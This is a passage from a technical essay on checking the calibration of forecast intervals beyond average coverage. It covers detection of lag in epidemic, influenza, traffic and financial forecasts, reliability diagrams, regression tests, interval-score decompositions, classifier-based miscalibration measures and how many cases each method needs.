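The baseline scored better than most of the teams in the rising and falling phases, even though its flat line was wrong about the direction in both. Lopez and colleagues attribute its better scores entirely to its wider intervals. The teams had tried to forecast the trend but had been too confident, so they were penalized more than the baseline. Scoring better than overconfident competitors therefore doesn't show that a forecast responds to changes on time.

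Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, including the Hub's leaders, found a larger contrast between average and weekly coverage in the Hub's ensemble. Its one-week-ahead 95% intervals covered between 89% and 92% of outcomes for cases, hospitalisations and deaths, which they considered reasonable if slightly low. However, weekly coverage for cases and hospitalisations stayed below 50% for sustained periods, especially at longer horizons. They took several consecutive weeks of low coverage, in several different waves, as evidence of systematic miscalibration. A single such week might be due to chance, since one wave affects many states at once.

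In September 2021, the Hub stopped including case forecasts beyond one week and hospitalisation forecasts beyond 14 days in its official ensemble. Its leaders had adopted an informal rule that coverage of the 95% intervals should never stay below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. The rule detects long failures that an average would understate, but very wide intervals would always satisfy it, so the leaders also compared the ensemble's scores with the baseline's.

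Forecasts of deaths did not have these long lapses. Lopez and colleagues point out that reported cases are an early signal of deaths, whereas the usual surveillance data contain no comparable signal for cases. This fits the idea that the way to reduce lag is to use earlier information.

### Influenza admissions

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports the average and worst single-week coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals across US states and territories.

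| Season | Horizon | Coverage over the season | Coverage in the worst week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 1 week | 89% | 75% |
| 2021–22 | 4 weeks | 83% | 62% |
| 2022–23 | 1 week | 86% | 29% |
| 2022–23 | 4 weeks | 78% | 15% |

Coverage of 29% in the worst week is too low to dismiss, even allowing for two effects. The worst week of any season will look bad partly because the evaluator has picked it out, and forecasts for neighbouring states tend to miss together. The week fell in late November 2022, during a steep climb to a national peak of 26,600 weekly admissions in early December. One-week coverage over the whole season was only about four points lower than in the previous season, so the averages barely show how much worse the worst week was.

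Mathis and colleagues observe that most ensembles predict too little activity during steep increases and too much during steep decreases, especially when the timing of the peak is uncertain. Averaging probably contributes to this. If some models predict a peak next week and others a peak in a month, their median is flatter than either group's forecast.

The FluSight baseline is a persistence forecast too. Its distribution comes from all earlier weekly changes, each used once with its own sign and once with the opposite sign, so the median stays at the latest count. Frutos and colleagues give its national coverage for three seasons:

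| Season | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 32.7% | 63.5% |
| 2023–24 | 10.5% | 84.9% |
| 2024–25 | 35.7% | 71.4% |

In 2023–24, the 95% intervals contained most of the outcomes, but the 50% intervals contained barely one in ten. About three-quarters of the outcomes fell inside the 95% interval but outside the 50% interval. This is probably because most weeks on record are quiet, which keeps the middle of the distribution narrow, while a few turbulent weeks stretch its ends. Weekly changes during an epidemic are usually larger than in quiet weeks but smaller than the largest on record, so the outcomes fall in the outer parts of the 95% interval.

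The other two seasons show the limits of this mechanism. The baseline's 95% intervals contain the new outcomes only if past changes were large enough, and in 2022–23 more than a third of the national outcomes fell outside them.

### Peaks inside the intervals but at the wrong time

Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, evaluated the weekly forecasts they had produced for the Australian government, which predicted daily cases up to 28 days ahead. Coverage was reasonable in most waves, but the timing of turning points was persistently hard to predict. In the examples they show from March to May 2022, the four-week forecasts tended to predict much larger peaks than occurred, but the intervals still contained the actual peaks.

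Forecasts issued two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low than too high, while those issued in the week before or after it tended to be too high. An evaluator who pooled them could find little bias. In the first Omicron wave, when coverage was poor, the forecasts consistently placed the peaks about two weeks too late. Moss and colleagues say it was still useful for the government to know that cases would start to fall within weeks.

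Later in 2022 the team was able to shift the centre of its forecasts before cases rose. The forecasts reported on 11 June continued the downward trend in recent case counts. On 16 June the team received genetic data from New South Wales, which it could use to estimate how much faster the new BA.5 variant was spreading. Its next forecasts predicted an increase in every state and territory, although case counts were not yet trending upward. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July. Wider intervals might have contained the same outcomes, but they would not have indicated that a new wave was coming.

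Some users care most about the direction of change, which can be evaluated separately. The UK Health Security Agency sends hospitals and officials in England a 14-day forecast and the probabilities that admissions will increase, decrease or stay within 20% of their current level. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) found that the 90% intervals often had close to 90% coverage. For influenza, coverage was usually above nominal but dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected. At the national level, the most likely direction was correct 63% of the time for influenza and 56% of the time for COVID-19. Choosing among the three directions at random would be right a third of the time, so the forecasts were informative about the trend, but much less than their coverage might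 suggest.

Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, give a similar example for US COVID-19 cases. Their method, which matches recent data to a library of simulated epidemics, had close to nominal coverage at every level they checked, partly because its intervals were relatively wide. But it failed to forecast a dip in cases just before October 2020.

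### Neural forecasters and the choice of difficult cases

Time-series foundation models are neural networks that learn from many different series and forecast new ones without further training. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models on motorway speeds in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. They classed a period as free-flowing if speeds stayed above 55 miles per hour, congested if speeds stayed below 25, and transitional otherwise.

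One hour ahead, the models' 90% intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes in free-flowing traffic. In transitions, they contained 68% to 80% in Los Angeles and 55% to 72% in the Bay Area. The average error in the Bay Area was about 3 miles per hour overall and 11 in transitions. Because free-flowing traffic made up most of the sample, the overall averages did not reveal how poorly the models performed in transitions.

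Wang and colleagues attribute the misses to the shape of the forecasts. A road at the edge of congestion will usually either keep flowing or slow to a crawl, but the models' distributions had a single peak in between, at speeds that seldom last. Adaptive conformal inference, which changes only the width of the intervals, raised coverage in transitions by at most three points. Replacing some of the simulated speeds with ones that had followed similar conditions in the past raised the lowest coverage figure from 55% to 71%, but made the intervals 50% to 80% wider.

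However, Wang and colleagues classified each period by the speeds that occurred in it, which nobody knew when the models made their forecasts. Even a correct forecast can have low coverage in groups formed this way, as it did in the earlier example on days that turned out to be volatile. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that when the outcome is hard to predict, evaluating forecasts only on extreme outcomes discredits even the most skilful forecasts available.

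In the random walk, the ideal forecast's coverage is 90% over all steps. It falls to 68% over steps in which the series moves by more than one standard deviation, which make up 32% of the total, and to zero over those in which it moves by more than 1.645 standard deviations. Lopez and colleagues' epidemic phases have the same weakness, because they depend on how fast the virus was spreading in the week being forecast.

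Selection probably does not explain all of the shortfall in the traffic study. A simple benchmark, which sampled from the speeds that had followed the current speed in the past, was tested on the same selected periods as the neural models and covered 82% of transitions in both regions. But its intervals may have been wider, so the difference between 82% and 55% is only a rough guide to how much a better forecaster could have gained.

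Selecting cases by outcome also gives forecasters a bad incentive. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that someone who expects to be evaluated only after a catastrophe does best to exaggerate the chance of one, because nobody will check the false alarms. It recommends grouping cases by the forecast instead. To test for lag, an evaluator needs to group cases by how the series had just moved, which was also known in advance.

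### How to detect lag

The most direct check is to split coverage by the size of the last change before the forecast. In the random walk, coverage is 90% after both large and small changes, but in the series with momentum it is about 50% after the largest tenth of changes and 94% after the rest. The evaluator should also separate rises from falls and count the misses on each side of the interval, because lag produces misses above it after a rise and below it after a fall, which would look balanced if pooled.

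Lag also shows inside the intervals, so it can be detected even when misses are rare. If one-step forecasts have the right median, each outcome should have a 50% chance of falling on the same side of the median as the previous outcome. In the momentum series, this happens 80% of the time, and runs on one side last almost five steps on average instead of two. In 100 cases, a correct forecast would usually produce between 40 and 60 such repeats, so 80 would be hard to attribute to chance. In the hospital's small epidemic, the first four errors are positive and the last four are negative, although every outcome falls within its interval.

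An evaluator can also correlate each error (the outcome minus the median) with the last change known when the forecaster issued the forecast. The correlation is zero for the random walk and 0.8 for the momentum series. The slope from regressing the errors on the last change, also 0.8 for the momentum series, is the fraction of that change that the forecaster should have added to the centre. These checks should use errors or one-sided misses, because misses of the whole interval are equally common after large rises and large falls and so have no linear correlation with the last change. A dynamic quantile test of whole-interval misses, with the last change as its only extra column, would therefore tend to fail to detect the lag.

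Plots of coverage over time can show when calibration is poor. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* plots coverage over rolling windows of 100 consecutive forecasts of daily bicycle rentals for three foundation models and finds it serially dependent. However, neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 forecasts, so the curve will drift even when the misses are independent. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) compares coverage with the daily cycle of electricity demand. In its example, adaptive conformal inference covers too much at night and too little at the switches between night and day. Those switches happen at predictable times, so the evaluator can group forecasts around them without selecting by outcome.

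When forecasts look more than one step ahead, successive errors can be correlated even if the forecasts are ideal. If a forecaster predicts a random walk four weeks ahead and issues a new forecast every week, successive errors have three of their four weekly steps in common. Their correlation is 0.75, and 77% of outcomes fall on the same side of the median as the one before. The evaluator can avoid this by using only every fourth forecast, or can correlate each error with the last change before the forecast. For an ideal forecast, that correlation is zero at any horizon. In either case, the last change must come from the data available on the day of the forecast, because a rise that is obvious in the revised figures may not have been visible at the time.

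## Checks that go beyond coverage, and what they require

An evaluator can check for lag by grouping cases by the last change in the series. Other faults require other groupings, and the evaluator often doesn't know in advance which groupings matter. Several methods search more widely for conditional miscalibration, but they need more data than counting hits does, and each misses some faults.

### Coverage in groups

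The simplest method is to compute coverage separately in each group and average the deviations from the nominal level. With $G$ groups and empirical coverage $c_g$ in group $g$, the coverage gap is

$$\mathrm{CovGap} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big|\,c_g-(1-\alpha)\,\big|.$$

The gap is about 10 percentage points for the constant interval of ±3.85, which contains nearly all outcomes on calm days and 80% on volatile days. This measure gives a group of ten cases the same weight as a group of a thousand, so Braun and colleagues also define a version that weights each group by its number of cases.

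Even a perfect forecaster should expect some average absolute gap between each group's coverage and the nominal level, because chance deviations cannot cancel once their signs are removed. The grid operator has 28 groups by season and day of the week, with about 36 independent days in each. If the 90% intervals have correct coverage in all circumstances, the expected average gap is 4 points and the expected coverage in the worst group is only about 79%. An operator who looked at that group alone might search for a fault in, say, the forecasts for autumn Tuesdays.

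A simulation shows how large a gap chance alone would produce. The operator replaces each day's score with a random draw that has a 90% chance of being a hit, recomputes the gap, and repeats this a thousand times. A real gap larger than 95% of the simulated ones is unlikely to be due to chance. If hits depend on one another, the simulated draws must have the same dependence.

The choice of groups matters as much as their size. Grouping by interval width needs only the forecasts and outcomes, and it would reveal the fault in Hamill's forecaster. But it cannot detect a fault in the constant ±3.85 interval, because all the cases have the same width and fall into one group.

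Worst-slab coverage searches for a bad group instead of fixing the groups beforehand. Suppose each case comes with a list of numbers $x$, such as temperature, wind speed and hour of the day. A slab consists of all cases for which a weighted sum of these numbers lies between two limits:

$$a \le v_1x_1 + v_2x_2 + \dots + v_dx_d \le b.$$

The evaluator draws many random sets of weights, tries all limits that keep a minimum share of the cases in the slab (10% in Braun and colleagues' experiments), and reports the lowest coverage found.

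This search makes good forecasts look bad for the same reason as the search for the worst weekday. If conditional coverage is correct, every slab has expected coverage of 90%, but the evaluator reports the slab that happened to have the lowest coverage. More covariates give more ways to slice the data, which lowers that minimum further. In a simulation with eight covariates and 1,500 cases, Braun and colleagues found worst-slab coverage of 79% for correct 90% intervals. Even with 50,000 cases, the intervals still looked faulty by this measure. An evaluator can remove the bias by choosing the slab on half of the cases and measuring its coverage on the other half, though each step then uses a smaller sample.

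### Quantile reliability diagrams

Grouping cases by the forecast itself avoids having to list circumstances. A quantile reliability diagram plots each quantile forecast against an estimate of the quantile the forecaster should have issued in those cases. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. In an earlier example, peaks exceeded the operator's 95% quantile on 9% of the days when that quantile was 38 gigawatts and on 1% of the days when it was 40. The diagram would show a point above the diagonal at 38, because that forecast is too low, and a point below the diagonal at 40, because that forecast is too high.

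Real forecasts seldom repeat exactly, so the evaluator has to pool similar ones. Gneiting and Resin do this with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. It relies on the mild assumption that when the forecast is higher, the correct quantile is at least as high. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes the fit:

1. Sort the cases by forecast and treat each as its own group, with its outcome as the estimate.
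2. Find two neighbouring groups where the one with lower forecasts has the higher estimate.
3. Merge them and use the relevant quantile of their combined outcomes as the new estimate.
4. Repeat until the estimates never decrease.

Here is the result for five invented median forecasts, in gigawatts.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast median | 30 | 32 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Actual peak | 31 | 36 | 34 | 33 | 38 |
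| Fitted median | 31 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 38 |

The peaks fall from 36 to 33 as the forecasts rise from 32 to 35, so the algorithm merges those three days and gives them their median, 34. No non-decreasing sequence has a lower average pinball loss. The fit reduces the average absolute error from 1.8 gigawatts to 0.6, but five days are far too few to show that the forecasts were wrong. Much of the improvement comes from fitting random variation, and on the days with the lowest and highest forecasts, the fitted value equals the observed peak.

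Extreme quantiles need even more data. In a group of fewer than 20 cases, the usual estimate of the 95% quantile is the largest outcome. The curve for a 95% quantile is therefore unreliable wherever the algorithm has formed only small groups.

Gneiting and Resin add consistency bands, which show where the curve would usually fall if the forecasts were calibrated. When the forecaster has issued only single quantiles, they simulate new outcomes by adding randomly chosen past errors to the forecasts. They call this "crude yet viable", since it assumes that the errors are unrelated to the forecasts. If demand is harder to predict on days with high forecasts, the bands will be too narrow for high forecasts and too wide for the rest.

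The same isotonic fit can separate a general bias from conditional errors. Gneiting and Resin first measure how much the average pinball loss falls when they add the best single constant to every forecast. The further reduction from the isotonic fit measures conditional miscalibration, which an overall count of outcomes below the quantile cannot detect.

They applied these tools to the Bank of England's quarterly inflation forecasts, issued since 2004. For the 75% quantile one quarter ahead, the curve stayed fairly close to the diagonal. At horizons of four quarters or more, calibration was much worse, and the forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast equal to the 75% quantile of the same outcomes. Nobody could have known that constant in advance, so the comparison is somewhat harsh. The record also covered fewer than 80 quarters.

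### Regression tests

A straight line has only two coefficients, which makes it easier to test than an isotonic curve. For a forecast $\hat q_t$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, the evaluator assumes that the correct quantile given the forecast is

$$q_\tau(y_t \mid \hat q_t) = a + b\,\hat q_t$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the average pinball loss. If the forecasts are right given their own values, then $a=0$ and $b=1$. Economists call this property auto-calibration of the quantile. (For the limits of an interval, it is the property that the earlier table listed as quantile calibration.)

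Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2024), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, test several levels and horizons together, which avoids the false alarms that come from many separate tests. With $P$ cases, their statistic is

$$\hat U = P\sum\big[\hat a^2 + (\hat b-1)^2\big],$$

where the sum runs over all combinations of level and horizon. To find out how large $\hat U$ can become by chance, they draw blocks of consecutive cases at random, join them into an artificial record and refit the lines. They repeat this many times and record how far the new coefficients fall from the original ones. The blocks preserve the dependence between neighbouring cases. In simulations, blocks of ten worked well for thousands of daily observations, and blocks of four for hundreds of monthly ones.

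Fosten and colleagues applied the test to value-at-risk forecasts for the S&P 500 from a GARCH model, at levels of 1%, 2.5% and 5% and horizons of one to ten trading days. The test rejected auto-calibration, and the miscalibration was worse at longer horizons and more extreme levels. The forecasts tended to understate risk in calm periods and overstate it in stressful ones. For example, an intercept of −1 and a slope of 0.8 would correct a forecast return of −2% to −2.6% and one of −8% to −7.4%. A count of exceptions could miss this pattern because understating risk raises the count and overstating it lowers the count.

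The evaluator can also add variables to the regression, such as the last change in the series. Their coefficients should be zero if the forecaster has used the information in them.

The main weakness of the test is that it fits a straight line. If a forecast quantile is too low when it is very low or very high, and too high in between, the best-fitting line may still be the diagonal, and the forecasts would pass despite being wrong at nearly every value.

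### Decomposing the interval score

Allen and colleagues decompose the average interval score by comparing the issued intervals with two alternatives. One is the best constant interval, which runs between the relevant quantiles of all the outcomes. The other is a recalibrated interval, which uses the correct quantiles given the interval that the forecaster issued. Let $S$ be the average score of the issued intervals, $S_{\text{const}}$ that of the constant interval and $S_{\text{recal}}$ that of the recalibrated ones. Then

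$$S = \underbrace{S_{\text{const}}}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{(S_{\text{const}}-S_{\text{recal}})}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{(S-S_{\text{recal}})}_{\text{miscalibration}}.$$

Uncertainty measures how hard the outcomes are to predict without information about the individual case, and it is the same for all forecasters. Discrimination measures how much the information in the forecasts could improve the score over that of a constant interval. Miscalibration is the part of the score that the forecaster could remove by relabelling the forecasts correctly, without new information.

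The table gives the expected values for 90% intervals in the earlier simulation, where $\mu$ is the mean of the outcome.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, $\mu$ ± 1.645 | 5.83 | 1.71 | 0 | 4.13 |
| Climatological, ±2.33 | 5.83 | 0 | 0 | 5.83 |
| Double width, $\mu$ ± 3.29 | 5.83 | 1.71 | 2.46 | 6.58 |

Compared with the ideal forecaster, the one with double-width intervals loses only through miscalibration, and the climatological one only through lower discrimination.

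With real data, Allen and colleagues estimate the recalibrated intervals by isotonic distributional regression, which fits a whole distribution to each case. The method assumes that outcomes tend to be higher when both limits of the interval are higher. The issued limits satisfy this ordering, so the best ordered fit cannot score worse on the same data. The estimate of miscalibration is therefore never negative, and random variation raises it above zero. Even the ideal forecaster had a positive estimate in a simulation with 1,000 cases, though this estimate shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Allen and colleagues advise using at least 500 effectively independent cases.

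The decomposition was applied to eight methods for producing 90% intervals on three datasets: pupils' achievement in Tennessee schools, bicycle rentals in Washington and comments on Facebook posts.

| Data | Test cases | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School achievement | 433 | 87–91% | 0.17–0.22 | 0.22–0.28 |
| Bicycle rentals | 2,178 | 88–90% | 0.59–2.21 | 0.79–3.30 |
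| Facebook comments | 8,190 | 89–91% | 1.11–3.72 | 4.34–12.59 |

Coverage was near nominal for every method, but the worst interval score was about four times the best for bicycle rentals and three times the best for Facebook comments. Every method also had a positive miscalibration estimate. Allen and colleagues take this as a sign that none of the forecasts were conditionally calibrated, but it is weak evidence on its own, because the ideal forecaster would also have a positive estimate. The differences between methods are more informative. On the Facebook data, one version of random forests had 90% coverage and an average width of 1.62, both close to those of the unadjusted neural network, but its interval score was 7.56 against the network's 4.34. The two discriminated about equally well, so most of the difference in score came from miscalibration.

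For the school data, most methods had more miscalibration than discrimination, so they scored worse than a constant interval. With only 433 cases, overfitting probably inflated both estimates. However, it inflates them by the same amount, because both are calculated from $S_{\text{recal}}$, so it cannot explain why miscalibration was larger.

The method also cannot pool nested intervals, because neither is higher than the other. In an extreme case, a forecaster of daily share returns might centre every interval on zero and vary only the width. If no two widths were the same, the method would pool no cases and fit every outcome perfectly. The estimated miscalibration would then equal the forecaster's whole score, even if every interval was correct. Allen and colleagues recommend the decomposition only when most pairs of intervals are comparable. On the school data, only 51% of pairs were comparable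 for one forecasting method, which probably explains its high estimates of both discrimination and miscalibration.

### Why a low score does not certify calibration

When a score is decomposed into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, high discrimination can outweigh substantial miscalibration. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, give an example with 1% quantile forecasts for daily returns on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the end of 2021. Uncertainty was 5.579 for all three methods. They recalibrate with a straight line because isotonic fits tend to overfit and their behaviour in large samples of time series is not well understood. With the linear fit, they can test whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or in discrimination.

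| Method | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | p-value for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

HAR, a model that uses price movements within each trading day, had the best score but was the most miscalibrated. A regression test clearly rejected its calibration. Historical simulation, based on the last 250 days, had by far the worst score but was the only method that passed the test.

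That pass is not strong evidence of calibration either. The 14 years should contain only about 35 returns below a correct 1% quantile, so the test has little to work with. It also considers only the value of the forecast, not the runs of misses typical of historical simulation. A bank that chose the only method to pass would get the least informative forecasts. It would do better to recalibrate HAR: without its estimated miscalibration, HAR's score would be 3.75, against 5.04 for historical simulation. (Both figures are optimistic, because the correction uses the same data.)

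### Predicting the misses

If an interval has 90% coverage in all circumstances, no one can improve on predicting a 90% chance that it will contain each outcome. Braun and colleagues test this by training a classifier to estimate that chance from what was known about each case beforehand. They then check whether its estimates beat a constant 90% on cases not used in training.

Let $Z$ be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, $h(X)$ the classifier's probability of a hit in circumstances $X$, and $\ell$ a proper score for probabilities, such as the squared error $(h(X)-Z)^2$. Braun and colleagues call their measure the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT):

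$$\mathrm{ERT}(h) = E\big[\ell(1-\alpha,\,Z)\big] - E\big[\ell(h(X),\,Z)\big].$$

For the constant ±3.85 interval, a classifier given the kind of day can predict a hit with probability 100% on calm days and 80% on volatile ones. Its expected squared error is 0.08, compared with 0.09 for always predicting 90%, so the ERT is 0.01. This equals the average squared difference between conditional and nominal coverage, since coverage is off by 0.1 on both kinds of day.

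A less accurate classifier might predict 95% and 85%. Its expected error would be 0.0825 and the ERT only 0.0075. With a proper score, no prediction based on $X$ has a lower expected error than the true conditional coverage, so the ERT of any classifier is a lower bound on the true value. This holds for expected errors on new cases, so the evaluator needs to test the classifier on cases not used to train it. Braun and colleagues divide the data into five parts and predict each part with a classifier trained on the other four. Sampling error can still push an estimate above the true value or below zero.

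They recommend a version that estimates the average absolute deviation from nominal coverage:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sign}\big(h(X_i)-(1-\alpha)\big)\,\big(Z_i-(1-\alpha)\big).$$

For this version, the classifier only has to predict correctly whether coverage is above or below 90%, which is easier than estimating it exactly. The evaluator can also separately add up the cases with predicted overcoverage and those with predicted undercoverage to see whether the intervals are mostly too wide or too narrow.

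Braun and colleagues compared several measures on 1,500 test cases from a simulation with eight covariates, only one of which affected how variable the outcome was. One set of 90% intervals had a constant width and the other had the correct limits for each case.

| Measure | Constant width | Correct intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average deviation | 9.8 points | 0 |
| ERT, absolute version | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
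| Coverage gap | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% |

The coverage gap hardly differed between the two. The groups used to compute it came from a clustering algorithm that used all eight covariates, so most groups mixed easy cases with hard ones. On eight real datasets, the choice of classifier also made a large difference. LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, recovered on average 69% of the largest deviation that any classifier found, while clustering recovered 34%. In another comparison, on 12 datasets, conformal methods designed for conditional coverage had the smallest deviations, but their prediction sets were often larger.

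An ERT near zero applies only to the covariates the evaluator supplied, because a classifier cannot detect a fault that depends on information it lacks. The covariates should include the limits of the interval, or the forecaster who randomly issues infinite and empty intervals will pass. Even with the limits included, the unfocused forecaster would pass, because its intervals have 90% coverage in all circumstances although both quantiles are wrong. The evaluator can detect this error by training one classifier to predict outcomes above the upper limit and another to predict outcomes below the lower limit, each with a target of 5%.

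For time series, it is also safer to train the classifier on earlier years and test it on later ones. If the evaluator divides the days at random, the classifier may train on Monday and Wednesday and then predict Tuesday, which shares much of their weather.

### Short records

Many forecasters will never have thousands of cases. An influenza season lasts some months, and a central bank issues four inflation forecasts a year. The table shows how much a forecaster can learn about 90% intervals from a given number of cases, if the cases are independent. The last column gives the difference in coverage between two equal-sized groups, such as calm and volatile days, that a test at the 5% level would detect about 80% of the time.

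| Cases | Expected misses | Standard error of coverage | Detectable difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.2 points | about 24 points |
| 500 | 50 | 1.3 points | about 7.5 points |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.4 points | about 2.4 points |

With 50 cases, the objection is largely right, because five misses are too few for a reliability diagram of a 95% quantile or for training a classifier. The evaluator can still make one comparison chosen in advance. For example, if half the days in the record were expected to be volatile, the probability that all five misses would fall on those days by chance is 1 in 32. Counting how often successive outcomes fall on the same side of the median is more powerful, because it uses every case. The persistence forecasts of the series with momentum would have about 39 such repeats, compared with the usual 18 to 31. The evaluator can also compare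 interval scores with those of a persistence forecast for the same weeks.

With 500 cases, comparing a few groups becomes reasonable. Coverage in each of four 125-day seasons would have a standard error of 2.7 points. A regression test of the 95% quantile has about 25 exceedances, and the score decomposition is just about usable. The standard error of the absolute ERT is about 1.3 points, but the classifier has only about 40 misses in each round of training, so it will probably detect only simple patterns.

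With 5,000 cases, all of these methods are practical. The evaluator can compare ten groups, each with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, draw reliability diagrams for the outer quantiles, and use a flexible classifier.

The sample size that matters is the number of effectively independent cases. If FluSight's 53 places are equivalent to only eight or nine independent cases a week, as in the earlier example, the 1,590 forecasts in a 30-week season are equivalent to about 260, or fewer if misses persist from week to week.
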